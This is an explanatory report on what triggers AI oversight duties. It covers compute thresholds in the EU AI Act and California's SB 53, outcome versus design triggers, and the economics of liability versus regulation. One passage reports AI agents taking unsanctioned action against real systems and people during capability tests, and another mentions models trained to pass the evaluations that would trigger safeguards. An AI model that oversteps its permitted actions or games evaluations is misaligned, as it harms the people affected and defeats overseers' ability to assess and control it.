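# Triggering AI oversight by observed outcomes or by design features and inputs

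## What can set off a duty to oversee an AI system?

Many duties in artificial intelligence (AI) laws, and in the safety policies that AI developers write for themselves, apply only once a stated fact, the trigger, is true. The trigger may be something the developer knows before anyone uses the system, such as how much computation went into training it, or something people have seen the system do, such as reject more women than men for a job. The choice of trigger affects how early a regulator can step in, which companies the rule covers and how easily they can avoid it. Legislators face this choice often. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

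### The parts of a rule

Besides its trigger, a rule needs a scope condition (a test of who or what the law covers), a duty, and an enforcer. AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the most powerful AI models, includes all four. The scope condition is met by "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The trigger is a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over such a model that causes a death or an injury. The duty is to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, according to a press release from the California State Senate. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, so even a fatal incident triggers a duty to report but no duty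 to compensate under this law.

California's reporting duty applies only to developers who first meet the law's scope condition, so a developer whose models all fall below 10^26 training operations owes no report, whatever those models do. In the law's opening findings, legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need further legislation.

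The same fact can be a scope condition in one law and the trigger in another. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit for counting training computation). As *Beyond Training* (2026) describes, crossing that threshold is enough to bring additional obligations, even if no incident has occurred.

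A trigger also depends on definitions and data that the rule itself may not supply. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI incidents against eight criteria for deciding which ones deserve an international response. They concluded that a trigger works only if someone has defined the event and someone holds the data that would reveal it. For instance, a developer may notice that a thief has copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but never learn whether the theft later hurt anybody. Yet SB 53 counts the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

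### From the training budget to the injury

The possible triggers can be ordered roughly by when they arise. Training compute comes first, because a developer can estimate it while drawing up a budget, before training begins. A rule based on training compute sets a compute threshold. Architecture, the internal design of the model, comes at about the same point. A financial regulator, for example, could limit lenders to simple kinds of model that its staff can understand. Data comes next. A rule may forbid a lender to train a model on applicants' race. It may also treat the size of a data set as a sign of power, as the EU AI Act allows its regulator to do. Intended use is usually settled before release as well. The same Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons, whichever model is used. All of these are input triggers, which depend on how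 a developer built the system or what it is for.

Test results can trigger oversight once a model exists. Several AI developers have set themselves capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability. When a developer judges that a model has reached one of these levels, it is supposed to apply specified safeguards.

Outcome triggers apply after release and depend on what people have observed the system do. The mildest is a disparity. If an employer's screening software selects men at a higher rate than women, the gap can open a review under the doctrine of disparate impact, which holds that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effect. The next trigger is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules already require investigators to look into near misses. The last trigger is harm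 itself, and most of the incident-reporting duties in SB 53 and the EU AI Act apply only after it occurs. However, some harm builds up across a large population of users without any single event that could be reported.

### Why test results belong to neither side

Lawyers usually divide rules into *ex ante* (before the event) and *ex post* (after it). Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, add a stage between the two, which they call *ex-interim*, when a model has been trained but not yet deployed. A bank can give its regulator the trained model to examine at this stage. Human decision-making has no equivalent stage, because a bank cannot completely describe how a loan officer will judge next year's applicants.

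The argument for using this stage is that outcomes depend on luck as well as conduct. The number of borrowers who default depends on the lender's model, who applies and how the economy turns out, so a regulator who punishes defaults will sometimes punish a lender for a recession. In the December 2024 draft of their chapter, Gillis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical numerical example. A lender chooses between a risky model and a conservative one, using training data that give some indication of whether good or bad times lie ahead. The regulator wants it to lend widely in good times and cautiously in bad ones.

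- Left alone, the lender always picks the risky model. It expects a profit of 4, and the regulator's payoff is 2.
- Under a heavy penalty for bad outcomes, the lender always picks the conservative model, because even a well-judged risk might end badly. Its profit falls to 2.5 and the regulator's payoff stays at 2.
- If the regulator examines the choice before deployment and permits the risky model only when the training data support it, the lender expects 3.75 and the regulator 2.75, less the cost of the examination.

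The advantage disappears if the examination costs 0.75 or more. According to the draft, a lighter penalty would steer the lender just as well with these numbers. But the lighter penalty fails in a variant where good times are still possible after a signal of bad times, because the lender may then gamble on good times.

A test result resembles both an observed outcome and a design input. Like an injury or a disparity, it comes from observing how the system behaves, and like a compute figure, it is available before the public uses the system. It differs from a real outcome because the examiner chooses the circumstances, much as a banking supervisor invents a downturn to see how a bank would cope. A trigger that depends on test results is an evaluation trigger, and its usefulness depends on how closely the test circumstances match those of real use.

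A rule can govern one stage of an AI system's life while compliance is checked at another. Gillis and colleagues call these "rule timing" and "scrutiny timing", and their main example is disparate impact. A disparity in actual decisions starts the review, but the central issue is then whether the employer had a business justification for the screening policy. Answering that requires examining how the developer designed the model and what it was meant to predict. In the lending example, a regulator who examines the model only after a risky loan policy has met bad times gets the same behaviour from the lender at a quarter of the expected cost.

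It can be hard to tell when testing has become deployment, because developers test repeatedly, sometimes on a small scale with real users. Tests can also have real consequences. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) proposes that duties begin when a system does work that its organisation relies on, gains access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards, as an alternative to drawing a sharper line between testing and deployment.

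### Two other ways of sorting triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, focuses on thresholds, which it defines as rules that compare a quantity with a fixed value. Instead of arranging them by time, it sorts them into four groups by what the quantity describes, and pairs each group with an example from outside AI.

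| Family | Possible quantity for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs |
| Cost | Computation used in training | The US Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit, or could emit, 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
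| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra scrutiny on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

The Clean Air Act fits poorly in the cost row, since tons of pollutant are much closer to a measure of harm than of spending. The scheme is still useful because it includes facts about the company that a timeline of the model leaves out. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of those facts because a headcount threshold could miss a small firm with a very capable model (they cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek) and catch a huge manufacturer that is only experimenting. By default, they advise picking the family that matches the purpose of the rule, so a law meant to shelter start-ups would use company size and a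 law meant to prevent misuse would use what the model can do.

Schwab and colleagues read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but neither the United States nor China, and found 127 provisions that forbid something. They sort these prohibitions by what they target. A use prohibition targets a particular application, regardless of how capable the system is. A capability prohibition targets what a system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. An outcome prohibition targets a harmful result, regardless of design or intent.

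Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, and none of the 127 includes a capability threshold at which it takes effect. These figures describe what governments have drafted more than what they enforce, and the team chose its jurisdictions for their range, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They suggest that lawmakers outside the two leading AI powers have mostly regulated conduct, which affects when a regulator can act. A regulator can test for a capability before release and can learn a company's declared purpose early, but customers' actual use comes later. As Schwab and colleagues point out, a regulator can enforce a ban on a use only once someone has broken it.

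The two schemes classify training compute differently. Bommasani and colleagues put it under cost, while Schwab and colleagues put it under capability in their classification of how legal definitions bring systems into scope. Both labels are defensible because compute is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the risk a rule is meant to address.

### Four tests for a trigger

**Measurability** is whether people can establish the fact that triggers the duty, agree on how to do so and let outsiders check the answer. There are fairly authoritative methods for counting training compute, but outsiders may be unable to observe the size of a training data set. California's SB 53 includes part of this test. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, considering how simply, early and verifiably a company can determine that the law covers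 it.

**Lag** is the time between a danger arising and the trigger operating. A long lag delays the response and rules out some duties altogether. As Bommasani and colleagues observe, a developer that discovers only after deployment that it has crossed a threshold can hardly be expected to have followed special practices for its training data. A trigger based on observed events can still have a short lag. For example, under the World Health Organization's rules, a single case of smallpox obliges a country to notify.

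**Gaming** means changing what is measured, or how it is reported, without changing the risk. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer might train a model to pass the evaluation that would otherwise trigger safeguards. More crudely, a company that alone decides whether a rule applies to it can conclude that the rule does not. Bommasani and colleagues cite New York, where such discretion led to widespread "null compliance".

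**Fit with the risk** is how well a trigger catches dangerous systems and leaves out harmless ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues against relying on general benchmark scores alone, because a model trained on certain specialised data might score poorly on them and still be dangerous in one field. Training-compute thresholds don't count inference, the computation a model uses when it is running, although developers can raise a model's performance by spending more of it. None of the regimes that *Beyond Training* compares attaches any duty to inference.

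A trigger that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* considers a cap on the total inference compute a company may use on a system before it has to comply with the rules. Such a cap would be harder to game than a definition of "deployment", but the amount of compute might have little to do with how dangerous the system is.

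## When is it better to act on a proxy, and when to wait for harm?

A rule triggered by a proxy applies early but burdens some harmless systems, while a rule triggered by harm applies only after some damage has happened. Economists have long studied a similar choice between safety regulation, which sets requirements in advance, and liability, which makes whoever caused an injury pay for it afterwards. Most of their examples are about fires, pollution and medicines, but much of the reasoning also applies to AI.

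### Four factors that decide between regulation and liability

The legal economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which method works better.

The first factor is who knows more about the risks. If companies understand their own risks better than the government does, liability has an advantage, because each company can choose precautions to suit the harm it might have to pay for. A regulator who can't tell which companies are riskier has to set one standard for all. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, calculated that the best single standard suits a company of average risk, so the safest companies take too much care and the most dangerous take too little. An AI developer usually knows its own model better than a regulator does, but a regulator who receives incident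 reports from every developer may see a danger that no single developer has noticed.

The second factor is the chance that a company can't pay for the harm, and the third is the chance that nobody sues. In Shavell's model, a company bases its precautions on what it expects to pay after an accident, which is the probability of a lawsuit multiplied by the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. If a developer with $1 billion in assets had an AI model that could cause a $100 billion disaster, it would take only as much care as a $1 billion disaster would justify, even if a lawsuit were certain. If victims sued only half the time, it would expect to pay $500 million.

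The fourth factor is administrative cost. Courts spend money only when something goes wrong, so relying on them can cost less than regular inspections. But millions of separate lawsuits over polluted air could easily cost more than a rule about chimneys.

Liability works poorly for irreversible catastrophes, because nobody could pay for the damage, and for harm that nobody can trace, because victims wouldn't know whom to sue. Shavell concluded that the law was broadly sensible in using liability for ordinary accidents and regulation for serious hazards to health and the environment. AI poses both kinds of risk. Quoting a shop's customers the wrong price resembles an ordinary accident, while helping someone make a pathogen resembles an environmental hazard.

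### Why harm is a cheap trigger

Waiting for harm saves money on enforcement. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) illustrates this with an example about restaurants. Under the negligence rule, someone who causes an accident pays only if their precautions were inadequate. In the example, a $2,000 sprinkler system cuts the long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, reducing expected harm by $3,000. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500.

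A regulator who inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each, while a court checks only those that have had a fire. The threat of paying $100,000 is enough to make restaurants install sprinklers, so only 1% of them have fires and the court spends an average of $5 per restaurant.

Random inspections narrow the gap. With a maximum fine of $100,000, inspecting 2% of restaurants is enough to make sprinklers worth buying, which brings the average cost of checking down to $10. But lawsuits don't have to follow every fire either. If half of fires led to one, a restaurant without sprinklers would still face a 2% chance of paying $100,000, and the average cost of checking would be $2.50. Lawsuits remain cheaper because sprinklers reduce the number of fires, and therefore court cases, but not the number of inspections needed.

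Shavell points out that a regulator who investigates only after an accident makes the same saving as a court, as in the lending example from Gillis and colleagues. An outcome trigger is therefore most attractive where examinations are expensive and accidents are rare, as is the case in much of AI.

That holds only while the company can pay. A restaurant with assets of $10,000 that goes without sprinklers has an expected loss of $400 in court, so it won't spend $2,000 on them. If an inspector is certain to visit, any fine between $2,000 and $10,000 would be enough to make it install them. The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker when it is hard to prove who caused the harm, which an inspector doesn't need to do.

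### Why the two can work better together

Economists had generally treated regulation and liability as substitutes. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) argued that one can correct the failings of the other. Governments often use both. American drug makers, for example, must test a medicine before selling it and are still liable for the injuries it causes.

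The model in their 1987 working paper starts from a company that doesn't know how much care a court will demand. The company increases its level of care, x, until the cost of a little more equals what it saves:

C′(x) = −A′(x)R(x) + A(x)q(x)

Here C is the cost of care and A is the expected cost of accidents. R is the probability that a court would find x inadequate, and q is the rate at which that probability falls as x rises. The first term on the right is the saving from fewer or milder accidents, and the second is the saving from a better chance of winning in court.

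When courts are fairly predictable, companies take more care than is worthwhile, because a little extra care greatly improves their chance of winning a lawsuit. They take too little when courts are very unpredictable, because extra care then hardly changes that chance. Kolstad and colleagues gave car accidents as an example of little uncertainty and genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of a lot. AI is probably closer to genetic engineering, since courts have had little time to settle how much testing a developer owes the public.

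A minimum safety standard can correct the shortfall. The standard should be lower than the ideal level of care, because fear of liability will push companies some way above the standard. Shavell's model leads to much the same conclusion, but it assumes that some harms bring no lawsuit and some companies can't pay for all the harm they cause, rather than that courts are unpredictable. If companies already take too much care, adding a standard makes the excess worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title as the 1990 article, described that article's central claim as a conjecture and set out to complete the analysis.

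All this assumes that liability has some effect. Kolstad and colleagues suggested relying on regulation alone where a successful lawsuit is impossible, as with new harms whose consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic, or harms that affect many people but are too small for any victim to notice. Death and serious injury cause a related problem, since no payment fully compensates the victim. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that when potential victims can affect their own exposure to such risks, negligence liability alone is inefficient and the best policy may combine it with regulation.

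A lenient compute threshold for AI is therefore easier to defend if victims can successfully sue the developers it exempts. The same reasoning counts against letting a company escape liability because it obeyed the rules. As Shavell notes, regulators can't list every worthwhile precaution. For example, a fire code may require sprinklers without mentioning paper decorations hung next to hot halogen lamps.

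### Rules about technology, performance or management

A government must also decide what a rule will require once it is triggered. A technology-based rule requires a specific precaution, such as sprinklers. A performance-based rule sets a goal and lets companies decide how to meet it, an idea that *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces at least to the Hammurabi Code. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) drew attention to management-based rules, a less familiar kind that requires a company to plan how it will serve a public goal but lets it choose the means. They studied examples in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

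The choice between a technology-based rule and a performance-based one depends largely on what the regulator can know. A technology-based rule needs a precaution that works for nearly every company, as sprinklers do against fire, and AI has no agreed precaution like that. A performance-based rule needs a result that someone can measure. An employer's selection rates can be measured, and the employer can change them the next year if they turn out badly. An irreversible catastrophe can be measured only after it is too late to prevent, and the penalty for it can't exceed what the company owns. When harm can't be traced, the regulator has no result to measure.

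Regulators can use a management-based rule in either situation, because they can read a company's plan before anything has happened. The safety policies that AI developers write for themselves resemble this approach. Its weakness is that a company may produce an impressive plan without making its system safer. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that such rules involve regulators far more deeply in a company's work than other rules do, because regulators must intervene at several stages of production and because it is unclear what counts as "good management".

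A law can attach any of these requirements to any trigger. For example, it could demand a safety plan from every developer above a compute threshold, or only from developers whose models have already hurt someone.

### What a delay costs: an invented example

In a made-up example, developers release 200 models a year, 4 of which are dangerous. A proxy flags 20 models, including 3 of the dangerous ones. Reviewing a flagged model costs $2 million and prevents any harm the model would have done. A dangerous model that nobody reviews does harm for six months before someone notices and stops it.

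If each dangerous model does $5 million of harm a month, acting on the proxy costs $70 million: $40 million for reviews and $30 million of harm from the one dangerous model the proxy misses. Waiting costs $120 million, because all 4 dangerous models do $30 million of harm each. At $1 million of harm a month, waiting is cheaper, costing $24 million compared with $46 million for acting on the proxy.

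Let h be the monthly harm from one dangerous model, in millions of dollars. The proxy costs 40 + 6h and waiting costs 24h. They break even when 18h = 40, so the proxy is cheaper if the monthly harm per model is above about $2.2 million. The 18 is the number of dangerous models caught (3) multiplied by the lag in months (6), so doubling the lag halves the break-even point.

| Time before anyone stops the harm | Monthly harm per dangerous model above which the proxy is cheaper |
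|---|---|
| 1 month | $13.3 million |
| 3 months | $4.4 million |
| 6 months | $2.2 million |
| 12 months | $1.1 million |
| 10 years | $0.1 million |

The last row is close to the case where nobody can trace the harm. In that case, even a modest monthly loss justifies the reviews, provided a reviewer can recognise the danger in advance.

Irreversible harm also changes the calculation. If a dangerous model does all its damage at once, even a faster outcome trigger can't reduce that damage, although it may prevent a repeat. Acting on the proxy is then cheaper if one disaster costs more than $13.3 million, which is the $40 million spent on reviews divided by the 3 disasters prevented.

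The quality of the proxy matters as much as the lag. With a six-month lag, reviewing 20 models at random would catch 0.4 dangerous ones on average, so it would pay for itself only if each dangerous model did more than $16.7 million of harm a month. Reviewing all 200 models would cost $400 million and would be better than using the proxy only if the one dangerous model the proxy misses did more than $60 million of harm a month.

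The example leaves out the cost of delaying harmless models, which would count against the proxy, and the cost of investigating accidents, which would count against waiting. It also assumes that reviews never fail. Its least realistic assumption is that everyone knows how many models are dangerous. A regulator has to estimate that number, often from a record with no accidents yet.

### How much a clean record proves

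When no harm has been observed, statisticians can use the rule of three to estimate how high the rate of harm could still be. If harm has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without harm, a regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

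Three hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. We can't tell from a clean record whether the true rate is just under the limit, far below it, or zero.

How hard it is to gather enough trials depends on what counts as a trial. If the harm could occur in any conversation, each conversation is a trial, and a popular chatbot can gather 3 million in less than a day, far more than most laboratories could run and check by hand. Waiting for evidence from deployment is reasonable in that case, as long as someone would notice the failures. Even then, a failure rate of one in a million would cause 100 failures a day in a system with 100 million daily conversations.

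For a catastrophe, a single trial may be an entire model or an entire year. Ten years without a disaster show only that the annual probability is below about 26% (the rule of three gives 30%, but it is a rough approximation for so few trials). Showing that the annual risk was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years without a disaster under unchanged conditions, which is longer than any country could wait.

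The trials must also resemble real use. Three million ordinary requests provide little evidence of how a model will respond to a skilled attacker, or how it will behave after its developer connects it to new software.

### Should regulators watch behaviour instead?

The difficulty of making tests resemble real use is also the main argument for regulating what deployed systems do. In a commentary for Fortune, *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the computer scientist Stoica (2026) objects that AI rules focus on how developers build systems and how those systems perform in tests. Stoica argues that the law punishes people for committing crimes, not for being capable of them, as everyone is. Testing in advance would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist when the regulator certifies the model.

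Stoica, who co-founded the model-evaluation company Arena, would keep tests before release as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of real-world behaviour. Regulation would target demonstrable harm. It would prohibit AI systems from carrying out or enabling conduct that is illegal for a person, and would go no further. Obligations would increase with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Companies that monitored their systems and disclosed incidents in good faith would get some legal protection.

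The objection to testing is strong, but the analogy with people is weaker than Stoica suggests. The commentary's examples of regulated human activity are driving, medicine and running critical infrastructure, but drivers and doctors need a licence before they start. Autonomy is partly a design feature, so scaling obligations with it would bring back an input trigger. Punishing the act works fairly well for people because one person can usually do only limited damage and a court can usually identify who did it. Where an AI system's harm is equally limited and traceable, Stoica's approach has the advantages that Shavell found in liability. It would also work faster than a lawsuit if continuous assessment caught problems before they spread.

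The legal scholar Noam Kolt had already made the opposing case in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), arguing that policymakers have paid too little attention to unlikely, society-wide disasters from AI. He thinks the market won't correct this, because the organisations that build AI systems don't bear the cost of harm spread across a whole society. The rule of three supports his argument, because years of careful monitoring before a first catastrophe could look much the same whether the annual risk was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

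The same lack of data makes it hard to justify any proxy. If no catastrophe has happened, nobody can check whether the models that a rule flags are the ones that would cause one. A regulator has to judge the proxy by more common events, such as near misses or the results of dangerous-capability tests, and then decide how closely those resemble a catastrophe.

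## How do thresholds on training compute work, and do they still pick out the risky models?

A US executive order of October 2023 was the first rule to single out AI models by their training compute, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the research group LawAI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the EU had put a compute threshold into law, and California did so later that year. Such a threshold can apply before training begins, but compute is an input to training, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of it.

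### Counting the operations

A language model contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For a large model that uses all its parameters on every token, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

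A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13, or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, to train. That is 4% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the developer then trains the model further with another 10% as much computation, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of the Commission's worked examples, an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that. On those assumptions, 10,000 chips would take about 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 100,000 chips would take the same time to reach California's threshold of 10^26.

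The Commission accepts either method, as long as the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, which is below the 10^25 threshold, when it actually used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

### Which later training counts

Developers rarely release a model straight after pre-training, the first run on a large body of data. They fine-tune it on narrower data and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. A separate reward model often scores the attempts. Developers may also use synthetic data written by another model, or distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The EU has settled how to treat more of these cases than California has.

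| Computation | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts, unless the data are public | Not named |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Doesn't count | Not named |
| Training a reward model | Doesn't count | Not named |
| Safety tests | Doesn't count | Not named |

In the example, the extra 10% would take the model over the threshold if it went on reinforcement learning, but the Commission wouldn't count it if it went on training a reward model, and the total would stay at 9.6 × 10^24. The Commission also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. But it leaves out the computation for synthetic data that anyone can download, because that data may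 be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A developer could apparently lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

The answer changes again if a different company does the later training, because the European Commission generally treats that company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. An extra 10% falls well short, so the combined model could pass 10^25 without the additional duties applying to either company. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications would currently meet it.

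California counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but AGORA's text of the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the full 10^26 operations. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is therefore probably outside the law.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pre-training compute. The scaling laws that link compute to performance describe only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation, and companies fine-tune the same model too often to make remeasuring practical. The argument from size has since weakened. In a 2025 post written with staff of Google DeepMind, the research organisation Epoch AI put the growth in compute for reasoning training, much of it reinforcement learning, at about tenfold every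 three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, a count that left out later training would soon miss a large part of the total.

### The EU's presumption and its two corrections

The EU also has a lower threshold, which helps define "general-purpose" models. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only plays chess or predicts the weather doesn't count, however much computation its training took. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

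Article 51 of the AI Act then classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Since developers allocate computation before they start a large run, the two weeks can begin before training does. The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since 2 August 2026.

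A presumption based on compute can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. The Act lets a provider contest the first kind of mistake by arguing in its notification that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the provider can support this with benchmark scores or forecasts of them. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a capable model with good safeguards still poses the risk and needs continuous attention.

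Rebuttals should become easier to win as the best models improve. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission doesn't treat that as a fixed level. A model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP will therefore fall further behind, giving its provider a better case for escaping the duties. This makes sense for watching the frontier but less sense for preventing a particular harm, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a rival releases a more capable one.

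The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Better Regulation's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* lists what it must consider, beginning with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the computation or cost of training. Bommasani and colleagues summarise the annex's other criteria, which include test results and reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users, so the Commission can act on facts that emerge only after release.

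Designation is slower than the presumption, though. The extra duties apply as soon as a model crosses the 10^25 threshold, whereas under designation they apply only once the Commission informs the provider of its decision, so someone must first have noticed the model. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. *Article 51* requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The threshold is still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the figure, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically.

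### California's two tests

Crossing California's threshold of 10^26 operations brings a developer under SB 53, but only into its lighter tier. Most of the law's duties apply only if the developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Affiliates' revenue counts toward that total, so a company can't avoid these duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

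A developer that meets only the compute test has to report critical safety incidents and publish a short statement with each new model, covering details such as its intended uses and supported languages. A developer that meets both tests must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it has to summarise its assessments of those risks.

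The revenue figure was a political compromise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to the bill to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. According to the committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators had by September raised the figure to $500 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to satisfy opponents.

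They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. California's legislature therefore has to pass another law to change the threshold, whereas in Europe the Commission could change it without new legislation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the department might propose criteria based on what models can do, because more efficient training may lower the compute needed to train a model that could cause a catastrophe. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out the law, listed which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make.

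SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same number of operations and has the same weakness, but imposes lighter duties. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, which makes its crude threshold easier to accept.

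### New York, Illinois and the federal proposals

*Trust but Verify* reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's is the RAISE Act, and Illinois's is a bill, SB 315. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that addressed a gap in California's law by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation took more than $5 million worth of compute. That version also set the threshold for large developers at $100 million of compute spent on training frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

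No federal law has replaced the revoked executive order, which required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share safety test results. Leading developers have made their own proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model's deployment. Anthropic later proposed a testing system, modelled on aviation regulation, that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

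Anthropic's plan would need a more accurate trigger than OpenAI's. A harmless model included by mistake would have to be evaluated under either plan, but under Anthropic's its release could also be delayed. Agreement on who to cover may be hard to reach in either case. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, observes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

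### How many models are over the lines?

Developers seldom publish their compute figures, so most counts rely on outside estimates. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass California's threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and warned that so many models could make the threshold hard to operate.

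The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 17 months. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the EU raised its threshold tenfold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues advise, then after about 17 months the threshold would again be as far below the largest runs as it is today.

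An estimate of training compute may not be precise enough to show whether a law applies. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The whole range is above the EU's threshold, but California's threshold falls within it. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a compute figure when they release a model, so the public would have to rely on Anthropic to say whether Opus 4 legally counts as a frontier model.

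### Does more compute still mean more danger?

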